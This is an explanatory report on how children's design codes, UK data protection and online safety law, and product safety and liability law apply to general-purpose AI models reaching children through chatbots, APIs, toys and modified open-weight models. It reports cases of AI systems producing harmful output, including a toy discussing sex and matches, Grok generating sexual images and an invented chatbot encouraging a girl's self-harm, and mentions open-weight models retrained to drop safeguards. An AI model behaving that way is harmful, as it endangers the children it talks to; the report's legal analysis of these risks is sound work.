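# How children's design codes and product safety law apply to general-purpose AI models

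## How a general-purpose model reaches a child

A company trains a general-purpose AI model to do many kinds of task, and many different products can then use it. The same model may answer a chemistry question, run a customer service line and supply the voice of a teddy bear. Children now encounter these models in large numbers, and the law that protects them comes mostly from two older traditions, children's design codes and product safety law. Design codes set standards for how online services must treat young users. Product safety law sets requirements that goods, including toys, must meet before and while they are on sale. The United Kingdom, the European Union and several US states have begun to apply such laws to AI or to write new ones. They do not all hold the same company responsible, and more than one company is usually involved in getting a model to a child.

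### From developer to child

The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of it, which gives the model fluency and general knowledge, along with traces of any ugly material in the collection. In the second, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies. The model learns at this stage to answer talk of suicide with sympathy and a helpline number.

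A developer can put its model in its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also sell other companies access through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive replies. Companies that build an app, service or toy on someone else's model are app makers (statutes variously call them operators, deployers or providers).

When a child types a message into one of these apps, the app maker's server adds instructions and usually the earlier conversation, then sends everything to the developer's computers. The model's reply returns by the same route. The instructions, which the child normally never sees, might tell the model to act as a patient maths tutor or as a jealous boyfriend. Either company can also run a filter, a separate program that checks messages and replies and blocks some of them.

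An app store or shop comes last. It decides whether to list the product, what age rating to show and when to remove it, but it does not influence what the model writes.

Each company knows most about the part it controls. The app maker holds the account, so it has the user's date of birth if anyone asked for it, and it knows whom its advertising targets. The developer receives the user's text and learns nothing else about them unless the app maker passes it on. The app maker did not choose the training data and may have only a rough idea of how the model will behave in a long conversation with an unhappy user.

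Developers can still put strong pressure on app makers by cutting off their access to the model. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off the Singapore toy maker FoloToy after the consumer group PIRG reported that FoloToy's teddy bear would discuss sex and explain how to light matches. In NPR's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI's ban on endangering minors applies to "every developer using our API" and that it monitors for breaches.

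Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when PIRG's testers signed up to use developers' models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Google forbids app makers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini. Those claims may be false, since a maker might have reasons to name a famous model it does not use. Even so, the sign-up tests suggest that a model developer often does not know at the outset that a customer is building for children.

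### Four routes and one incident

The same harm can reach a child by four routes, and the law may treat each differently. This section compares the routes using one invented incident. A ten-year-old girl has fallen out with her friends. One evening she tells a chatbot that she feels worthless and wants to hurt herself. The reply agrees with her and encourages her to do it, and that night she injures herself. Such a reply is plausible. When Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates media for families, tested AI toys, 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children, including some that involved self-harm.

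The girl is using a chatbot that the developer runs under its own name. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from theirs, and Anthropic sets the minimum at 18, so she probably gave a false age or nobody checked. One company trained the model, wrote the instructions, ran the filters, opened the account and advertised the service, so any failure happened at that company.

A child may also reach the model by using an app that accesses it through an API, such as a homework helper or a companion chatbot, which California law defines as one able to keep up a relationship with a user and meet social needs. The app maker may have instructed the model to stay in character and always take the user's side, which conflicts with the developer's safety training. It may also have left out a filter it could have added. Or its instructions may have been sensible and the model gave a terrible answer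 anyway. The child can't tell these cases apart, and an investigator would need records from both companies to do so.

A general-purpose model can also reach a child through a toy, such as a plush animal or small robot with a chatbot inside. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), a warning to parents from a US children's advocacy group, lists Miko, Curio's Grem and the Loona robot dog among its examples, and says that companies market such toys for children as young as infants. The toy records the child's voice and sends it to the maker's server, which turns the speech into text, calls the model and sends back a reply for the toy to speak. Technically, this works like an app, but the maker of a talking bear can hardly claim not to know that children use it, whereas a homework app may have adult users. The toy is also a physical product with an importer and a retailer, which brings in product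 safety law that may not apply to an app.

*An app running a modified open-weight model.* Some developers publish a model's files so that anyone can download, run and change it. An app maker may use a version that it or a hobbyist has trained further so that the model no longer avoids discussing self-harm. The app maker runs this version on its own or rented machines, so the original developer cannot filter replies, notice a pattern in the messages or cut off access. The developer may not know that the app exists. Outsiders can also struggle to tell whether a product uses an open-weight model. After its suspension, FoloToy went on advertising an OpenAI model, while OpenAI told PIRG that the ban still stood. Landymore mentions three possible explanations: the claim was false, FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, or it had switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

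| Route | Trained the model | Wrote the instructions | Could filter the reply | Holds the account | Brought it to the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| App using an API | Developer | App maker | Developer and app maker | App maker | App maker, usually through an app store |
| AI toy | Developer | Toy maker | Developer and toy maker | Toy maker | Toy maker and shop |
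| Modified open-weight model | Developer, then whoever modified it | App maker | App maker | App maker | App maker, through a store or website |

Harm from a single bad reply is the easiest kind to follow, but probably not the only kind that matters. A November 2026 discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also considers harm that builds up over many conversations, even if none of them contains a forbidden sentence. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss this kind of harm.

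### How many children use chatbots

Ofcom released that paper alongside new survey figures on 24 November. The headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) compares children's use with that of adults, about two thirds of whom use chatbots. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's trade press summary, *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, puts daily use at 35% of child users. However, it gives the 81% as the figure for ages 11 to 17. If that is right, use among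 the youngest children is probably lower than Ofcom's headline implies.

In the United States, children's use of AI rises steeply with age. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and published the results in October. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly, compared with 26% of those aged 9 to 12. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, so much of the use by children under 13 presumably breaks the companies' terms, although some may be through products that admit younger children.

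Figures on emotional use vary much more, and seem to depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had ever gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A year later the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is far broader than Ofcom's "company or someone to talk to", so a pupil who asks whether she will pass chemistry could count as distressed in one survey and not in another.

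The JED Foundation also found that students who used AI in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether chatbots worsen distress or distressed students seek out chatbots. Anyone seeking damages from a company for the girl's injury faces the same difficulty in establishing causation.

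### Four kinds of law

A *design code* is a set of standards for how companies must build online services that children are likely to use. The British original, the Age Appropriate Design Code, has fifteen standards, including high privacy settings by default and a ban on using children's data in ways that harm them. The UK's data protection regulator issued it under data protection law, so it covers what a service does with a child's information and how its features steer her. A company can breach it even if nobody is harmed. In the girl's case, a regulator would look at the company's choices, such as whether it considered that children would use the service and what it did with the things she confided.

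A *platform safety duty* requires a company to assess the risk that children will encounter certain kinds of harmful material on its service and to take proportionate steps to prevent it. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes such a duty, and the material it covers includes encouragement of self-harm. But Parliament had social networks and search engines in mind, where the danger comes from other people's posts and pages. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot produce pornography. The girl's chatbot could easily fit that description.

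*Product safety law* applies earlier, at the point of sale. A toy maker must identify its product's hazards, meet set requirements and often have the toy tested before selling it. Importers and shops also have duties, and regulators can order a recall. Toy rules developed around small parts, sharp edges, flammable fabric and toxic paint. A talking bear can pass all those checks and still say something harmful, so the dispute is over whether a conversation can count as a hazard.

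*Product liability* makes producers, and sometimes sellers, compensate people after a defective product has harmed them. The girl's family would bring the claim in court, with no regulator needed. A breach of product safety law would be useful evidence for the family, but a maker that passed every required test can usually still face a claim. The family would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot, or the text it produces, is a product.

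Claims for compensation also differ in what the family must prove. In *negligence*, they must show that the company owed the girl a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Evidence that the company tested the model thoroughly could defeat the claim. Under *strict liability*, the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the company's carefulness is no defence. The difference is smaller in practice, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable safer alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. It still matters for companies in a supply chain. A small toy maker that bought a model it could not inspect may have a decent defence against a negligence claim but a much weaker one against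 a claim that its toy was defective.

None of these laws was written with all four routes in mind, so each leaves room to argue about which company it binds. OpenAI has said that it is up to the toy makers using its models to "keep minors safe". R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". Regulators, legislators and courts are now debating which company in the chain should have a duty to prevent a model's replies from harming children, in apps and chatbots as well as toys.

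## The view that existing design codes already apply

One view is that Britain already has most of the law it needs but has failed to enforce it. The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, makes this case most fully in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, arguing that the code already covers AI services. If companies followed all fifteen of its standards, the charity says, they could not profile and manipulate children or collect far more data than they need. The regulator has not confirmed that any service fully complies.

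Supporters of this view argue that existing codes apply because chatbots process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A chatbot needs a child's messages to produce a reply, and what she writes about her friends, mood or health is personal data. Data protection law applies to companies that store, send or analyse such information, whatever technology they use. Supporters therefore do not need to settle whether a chatbot resembles a search engine, which is a difficult question under the Online Safety Act, or whether a conversation can count as a hazard, which is a difficult question under toy safety rules. Data protection law also requires companies to assess serious risks before launch, so a regulator can step in before a child is hurt.

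### What the code covers

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write the code. According to its text, *Age appropriate design*, the code came into force in September 2020 with a year for companies to adapt. It is a statutory code of practice, not a separate law, so the ICO cannot fine a company simply for missing a standard. It must find a breach of the underlying data protection law, chiefly the UK GDPR. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account, and a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it used children's data fairly. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

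The code applies to almost any commercial service that a user requests online, including chatbot apps, websites and the services behind connected toys. It covers general wellbeing apps but not apps that specifically offer counselling. A companion chatbot sold as a friend is therefore covered, but an AI counsellor for teenagers might not be.

A service must also be "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. It considers whether the service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out, and a service meets the test if children already form "a substantive and identifiable user group". Ofcom found that eight in ten UK children use chatbots, so the maker of a popular chatbot would find it hard to argue that children are unlikely to use it. That figure is weak evidence about specialist apps, such as one built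 for accountants.

A company whose service is unsuitable for children can keep them out instead of making it child-friendly, and the code then does not apply. Writing "18+" in the terms of service is probably not enough. If evidence emerges that a significant number of children use the service anyway, the company must either follow the standards or tighten its restrictions.

### The standards that matter for a chatbot

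Companies must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration in design and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out what they will do with people's data, what could go wrong and how they will reduce the risks. A chatbot maker would have to consider what happens when a ten-year-old confides in its product, and could not reasonably omit self-harm from the risks it assesses.

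Besides high privacy by default, the code requires profiling to be off unless the company can show a compelling reason for it, taking account of the child's best interests. This could restrict a companion chatbot that builds a profile of a girl's quarrels and insecurities to tailor its replies. The code also bans uses of children's data "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", a demanding test while research on chatbots is at an early stage. Makers of connected toys must include effective tools for complying with the code.

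The standard on nudges bars design tricks that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. A chatbot that begs a child to keep talking may breach it if the purpose is to extract more information, but the standard does not clearly cover pleas that only keep the child online.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote some of this thinking into the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, the amended Article 25 has required services likely to be accessed by children to take account of "children's higher protection matters", according to the official business guidance *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* (2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq lists three such matters: how best to protect and support children using the service, their lower awareness of risks and of their rights, and their different needs at different ages. The ICO thinks a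 company that already follows the code will probably satisfy this duty, so the Act gives the code's principles a firmer legal basis but adds few new requirements. The ICO still has to revise the code, and it is writing a statutory code on AI that will cover children's data.

### Which company answers

A company's duties under data protection law depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data. *Joint controllers* make those decisions together, though they need not share responsibility equally. A *processor* handles the data for a controller, following its instructions. Processors have some duties of their own, such as keeping data secure, but the duties to assess risks and to design with children in mind fall on controllers.

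If a homework app sends a pupil's questions to a developer's model, the app maker is almost certainly a controller, but the developer's role is less clear. In its consultation paper *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO said the developer may be a joint controller, a processor or, if it merely supplied a product, not involved in that use of data. The developer's role depends on who has real influence over each use, and a contract does not necessarily settle it.

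The ICO leaned towards joint controllership for models that app makers can reach only through the developer, and urged developers to consider it. The developer chooses the training data and the model's architecture, which largely determine how the model behaves. An app maker often cannot see or change those choices, yet it may be named as the sole controller and left with risks it cannot identify or manage. The ICO was consulting on this position, and courts do not have to follow it.

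Technology companies disagreed. According to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, their prevailing argument was that developers are only processors once an app maker uses the model, because they then have too little influence. Some, including two developers, accepted that they might be joint controllers in certain cases. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers may sell access on non-negotiable terms that assume the customer is the controller.

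When the ICO audited companies selling educational technology to schools, most regarded themselves as processors, but almost 70% were controllers for at least some of what they did, according to Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on edtech*. A model developer that regards itself as a processor could likewise be a controller if it keeps children's conversations to train its next model. The ICO considers such training a separate purpose, which makes the developer a controller for it.

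### The Snap case

The ICO has already applied these rules to My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's model through an API. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. About 13% of its monthly UK users that April were aged 13 to 17. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), when a user sent a message, Snap passed it to OpenAI along with earlier messages, the user's city if they had shared their location, whether they were aged 13 to 17, and Snap's own instructions. Snap then checked OpenAI's reply against a list of terms and replaced it with an error message if it contained any of them.

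The ICO met Snap the day after the full launch of My AI and asked to see its impact assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and handed over four versions only after the ICO issued a formal notice. In them, Snap rated the risk to teenagers as "high" and wrote that other risks would be "compounded" for them, but gave no reasoning for the scores. It had listed no special measures for teenagers before either launch. It had also removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice users saw when they first opened My AI, without explaining why.

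In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law. It proposed an order that would have stopped Snap using UK users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment, which would in effect have switched the chatbot off in the UK. Snap sent a fifth version of the assessment the following month. This version assessed My AI against each of the code's fifteen standards and identified seven risks, starting with harmful or misleading replies. It also acknowledged that teenagers might rely on My AI too much for emotional support and become isolated. Snap used the lower of a user's declared and estimated ages, instructed the model to adjust its answers for under-18s, and later let parents turn the chatbot off.

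On 21 May 2024 the ICO closed the case without penalty because Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements. The law also requires a company to consult the regulator before launch if a high risk remains after its safeguards, and Snap had not done so. Snap said the "high" rating should have read "medium" and that staff had copied the mistake through four versions. The ICO said this was odd in a process Snap called rigorous, but accepted a senior executive's signed statement.

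Supporters can point to changes that the ICO won from Snap within about seven months of a formal notice, without proof that any child had come to harm. But the ICO judged only whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, not whether My AI was safe, whether Snap used the data lawfully in other respects, or whether Snap was right that users would probably be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO told companies in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market, although Snap had been free to do so after launching My AI.

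The case barely addresses OpenAI. The ICO named Snap Inc. the sole controller after a dispute over whether Snap's British subsidiary shared that role. The published decision treats OpenAI as a processor and does not examine whether its control over the model made it a joint controller. OpenAI therefore avoided the duty at the centre of the case, even though its model generated the replies and Snap told the company which users were teenagers.

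### Enforcement since then

The ICO has since fined two companies over children's data, neither for a chatbot. The smaller fine, of £247,590, went to MediaLab, owner of the image-sharing site Imgur. According to the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026), MediaLab had no age checks, no valid basis for using the data of children under 13, and no impact assessment. The ICO linked these failures to the content children see, because personal information often determines what a site shows a child. Lewis Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026) reports that Imgur had already blocked British users in September 2025, shortly after the ICO announced that it intended to fine MediaLab.

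The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it did nothing to check ages until July 2025, and the ICO estimated that many younger children used the site. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) also warns that asking users to declare their own age is too easy to bypass where children may be at risk. This reasoning does not depend on Reddit being a social network, so a chatbot that bars under-13s but relies on users to declare their own age looks exposed to the same finding. Reddit appealed to the First-tier Tribunal in April 2026, so the ICO's reasoning may not be final.

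In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italian users' data, partly because the app did not keep children out. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found its age checks still inadequate.

Britain's ICO has also turned to developers, and is investigating xAI's chatbot Grok after reports that people used it to make sexual images, including of children. When it opened the case, it stressed that data controllers developing AI must identify and reduce risks to children, according to *ICO announces investigation into Grok*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The investigation was still open in October, when ten other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. These include clearer information, stronger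 ways to exercise data rights and tougher checks on safeguards, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). These changes show that the ICO can press developers as data controllers for their own training, but none of those reported deals specifically with what a model says to a child.

Most of the ICO's work on the code has concerned social media, video sharing and, more recently, mobile games. In August the regulator said that platforms' improvements had reached nearly five million child users, and that it was still considering action over age checks at six high-risk services (MLex, 2026, *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says*). The ICO is only starting to turn its attention to chatbots. In May an ICO official said the regulator was interested in how they gather and use personal data over time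 (Brandstätter, 2026, *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*).

### Does data protection reach the harm?

Critics can object that this law regulates the wrong thing. The ten-year-old girl came to harm because of what the chatbot told her, and a careful company could meet every standard, with high privacy settings, a thorough assessment and sound age checks, and still run a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer. Any fine would also go to the government, not to her family.

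Supporters have a good answer to part of this objection. The model produces its reply by processing the girl's own words, so it is hard to separate the use of her data from the harm. The ICO also held in the Snap case that an impact assessment must consider people's rights and freedoms generally, not only privacy, and Snap's own list of risks began with harmful replies. But the law then requires the company to assess the risk and choose reasonable measures, and sets no standard for the replies themselves. The ICO would probably also find it easier to prove that a company had skipped an assessment than that it had done one badly.

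The more serious weakness is that the codes may not cover the developer. If the developer is only a processor, it does not have the duties to assess risks and to design for children, although it knows most about how the model behaves. It can also argue that its API is a service for software companies and that children never access it. The ICO's idea of joint controllership would narrow this gap if the ICO applied it in a case, but it has not yet done so against a developer whose model runs another company's chatbot.

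The 5Rights Foundation mostly blames weak enforcement. It wants the ICO to enforce all fifteen standards together, say publicly what each company must change, and check that it has done so. Its *Five years of the Children's Code* also calls on the government to put the code into primary legislation (an Act of Parliament), which could turn standards that now guide the reading of other law into direct obligations. The charity points to the code's influence abroad, where American states have copied it and then had to defend their versions in court. Moving the code into an Act would not by itself cover developers, because the code would still apply to online services that children are likely to use. Parliament would have to name developers or say when they count as controllers. 5Rights has gone further in a separate proposal, its Children and AI Design Code.

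### The code on the four routes

The ICO's children's code is easiest to apply to a developer's own chatbot. The developer decides how to use children's data, so it is the controller and cannot pass the duty to anyone else. A popular chatbot would almost certainly meet the code's test of being likely to be accessed by children. If the developer bars children under 13 but only asks users to type in their date of birth, the Reddit decision suggests it has no lawful basis for using the data of under-13s who sign up anyway. The ICO could act on that without deciding whether the chatbot's reply to a child was unlawful.

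When an app uses a model through an API, the app maker is the controller and the Snap case is the obvious precedent. The ICO could ask whether the app maker expected children to use the app, assessed the risk of harmful replies and limited what the app remembered about a child. The model's developer would probably call itself a processor. That claim would be weaker if the developer had used the child's messages for training, or if the app maker had no real say over how the model handled them.

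A toy maker can hardly dispute that children are likely to access its product, and the code names connected toys. The maker would need a lawful basis for recording the girl's voice, and if it relied on consent, a parent would have to give it because she is under 13. The ICO can act against foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, though it may struggle to collect a fine from a small overseas toy maker. The shop that sold the toy has no duties under the code unless it also handles her data.

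If the app runs a modified open-weight model, the app maker is again the controller. The ICO suggested that those who modify such models on their own computers are controllers separate from the original developer. The developer remains responsible for the personal data it used in training and for any that the published files still contain. Before release, it also has to consider that it cannot recall the model and that others may remove its safeguards. But it never receives the girl's messages, so it has no part in processing them, and the code gives the ICO little power to hold it responsible for the reply she received.

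## The view that platform safety law should cover chatbots

Data protection law governs what a company does with the things a child tells its chatbot, but it sets no standard for the chatbot's replies. The UK government is addressing this through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks and search engines to protect users from harmful material. The Act already covers some chatbots, and ministers want it to cover more.

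Supporters of this view mainly argue that the current law is inconsistent. A chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share what it produces falls under the UK's Online Safety Act, while one that writes its own replies to a single person generally does not. As a result, "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). A parent choosing an app can't easily tell which kind it is. Ministers also argue that harm from chatbots is hard to spot because they talk to one person in private, often for hours.

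### What the Act already requires

The Act regulates user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A user-to-user service lets people share messages, images or other material with one another. These services include social networks, online games, dating sites and volunteer-run forums. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. A service that publishes pornography must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out.

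User-to-user and search services have two sets of duties. The illegal content duties protect people of all ages from illegal material. The children's duties apply if children are likely to use the service, and they also cover material that is legal to publish. A social network, for instance, must use proportionate systems to stop children encountering pornography or posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

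The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's duties that July. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, it can ask a court to order other companies to block access to a service or stop doing business with it.

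### When a chatbot falls outside

A homework app that answers only from its model can fall outside the Online Safety Act because it can meet all three of Ofcom's conditions for exclusion (no interaction with other users, no searching across websites, no pornography). Adding web search would make it a search service and adding group chat would make it a user-to-user service, though neither change affects how likely the app is to encourage a child to self-harm.

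Even a chatbot covered by the Act is only partly regulated. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the illegal content and children's duties cover what an AI generates only when users share it with each other or encounter it through search results. If the ten-year-old girl's chatbot could search the web but answered her without doing so, its reply would still fall outside those duties. Since the most popular chatbots can now search the web, this gap probably matters more than the one for chatbots wholly outside the Act.

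It is also unclear how the Act treats a chatbot that a social network runs itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of such a chatbot counts as regulated content, citing the AI accounts on Meta's Instagram as an example. The Act was written around material that users post, and the company's own bot is not obviously a user.

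### Two versions of Grok

Ofcom ran into these limits in January 2026. The AI company xAI offers its chatbot Grok through an account on the social network X and as a standalone service. People were using the X account to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether X had done enough to prevent such images from spreading.

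Ofcom also considered investigating xAI over the standalone service, but concluded that it could not do so over illegal images, because a user who made such an image there was dealing only with the chatbot, which was not searching the internet. Ofcom could still examine whether xAI needed age checks under the rules on pornography. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarked that understanding this outcome takes more than a superficial grasp of the Act.

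The case supports the government's argument well, because the same model could make the same image on X and on xAI's own service, but Ofcom could investigate only X. On the day Ofcom explained why it could not pursue xAI, the ICO opened an investigation into Grok under data protection law, which, despite its limits, applies to the developer. The investigation covers both X and xAI, and both the development and use of the chatbot.

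Coverage by the Act has not produced quick results either. By mid-October Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and set the children's duties aside without making findings. Ofcom had found that accounts with no age check could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Meanwhile, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

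### The power over illegal content

In February the UK government promised to make "all AI chatbot providers" comply with the illegal content duties. In April Parliament gave ministers the means to do so through section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain serious crimes.

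The power is broad within those limits. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small share of its content. Regulations can apply the existing illegal content duties, or similar ones, to AI services, require companies to report child sexual abuse material, and cover foreign services with links to the UK. They can also exempt particular kinds of service.

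The consultation opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. It asks how to close the gap, not whether to, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Besides chatbots, it covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk. They would face the same maximum fines as social networks. Some MPs have called for independent testing before launch, but the proposal does not require it.

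Ministers intend to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027 and must give it a progress report by the end of December 2026. The duties may take longer to come into effect. After the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, the illegal content duties took almost 17 months to come into effect and the children's duties took 21, largely because Ofcom had to write and consult on codes and guidance. Ofcom could move faster this time by adapting its existing codes and guidance, but children using standalone chatbots may well go without this protection for most of 2027.

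### Lawful replies that harm children

The new power may not clearly cover even the reply the girl received. Encouraging someone to seriously harm themselves is a crime only if done intentionally. A chatbot company does not intend its model to say such things, and a court is unlikely to find criminal intent in the model itself. Taylor Wessing points out that if a chatbot's output does not meet the Act's definition of illegal content, the company is not required to act on it. Ministers could deal with this in the regulations, since the power lets them change how the Act's definitions apply to AI-generated content. For example, the regulations could treat a reply as illegal if it would have been illegal coming from a person with the necessary intent.

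This power can't be used to give chatbots the children's duties, because it refers only to sections 9 and 10 of the Online Safety Act, which concern illegal content. It leaves out sections 11 and 12, which protect children from harmful content that may be lawful. A chatbot could give a twelve-year-old tips for hiding an eating disorder, or play a jealous boyfriend who sulks when she logs off, and its maker might not break any of the new rules. On a social network, the children's duties would cover the eating disorder tips if another user posted them.

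The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a second power, which covers lawful harms. They can restrict children's access to particular online services or features, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The Act also lets them choose an age from 13 to 16 at which children can consent to the use of their data. *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the government had promised to act quickly on a consultation about children's online safety that closed in May.

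So far the plans for chatbots are narrower than the children's duties. They would ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and require usage breaks for under-18s, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Breaks might help with harm that builds up over many conversations, but neither measure would stop the girl's chatbot from agreeing that she was worthless.

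The government's other measures for children mostly concern social media and images. A minister has said that the forthcoming ban on social media for under-16s will apply to platforms where users post material and interact, so it would exclude standalone chatbots. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced further child online safety measures* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists a package announced in July under platforms for user-generated content.

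On 8 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections against nude images into children's phones and tablets, and a rule that apps used by children must block nudity. Her opening statement, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), did not mention chatbots. A block on the phone could still stop a child from seeing an explicit image, whichever model made it, but it would do nothing about text. The block would cover images from apps running modified open-weight models, otherwise the hardest route to police.

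### Who counts as the provider

The *Online Safety Act 2023* places its duties on the "provider" of a service, which section 226 defines differently for each kind of service. The provider of a user-to-user service is the entity that controls who can use the part where users interact. The provider of a search service is the entity that controls the operations of the search engine, including the generation of responses. Both definitions include the words "and that entity alone", so two companies cannot share the role as joint controllers can under data protection law.

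For most other services, including sites that publish their own pornography, the provider is whoever controls what the service publishes. A person who makes an AI tool available on such a service counts as controlling what the tool generates. If a service is itself "generated by a machine", its provider is whoever controls the machine.

A developer that runs its own chatbot is the provider on any of these tests. When an app uses the model through an API, the app maker opens and closes the accounts, so it alone is the provider of any user-to-user service. The provider of a search service is less clear, because some developers sell web search as part of their API. The developer's system then runs the search and writes the answer, and the app maker only turns the feature on. Ofcom might argue that the developer controls the search operations, although the app maker could reply that it decides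 whether the service searches at all.

The machine test covers services that a machine generates, so it does not fit the app, which people designed and in which a machine generates only the replies. The developer runs the computers that produce those replies, but that does not make it the app's provider under this test. The test also does not widen the Act, since it identifies who provides a service but does not make that service regulated.

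A toy maker is in much the same position as an app maker. A toy that meets Ofcom's three conditions is outside the Act today. Once AI services are covered, being based abroad would not exempt its maker if the regulations used the existing test of links with the UK. A service can meet that test by having UK users as a target market, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

If an app uses a modified open-weight model, only the app maker could be responsible under platform safety law, because the original developer doesn't control who uses the app or what it produces. Criminal law may go further, as the law firm Wiggin says the Crime and Policing Act also makes it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

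Current law almost never covers a developer that supplies only an API. The new power could change that. An API is itself an internet service that generates AI content, so it appears to fit the definition of an AI service, and ministers could rewrite section 226 to name its developer. The government's announcement of the consultation does not mention developers that only supply other companies. The News International describes the proposal as covering "user-facing" AI services, but an API's customers are software companies. If regulations use that test, the duty will fall on the app maker, which may be unable to change how the model behaves. The ICO raised the same concern when it argued that developers should often be joint controllers.

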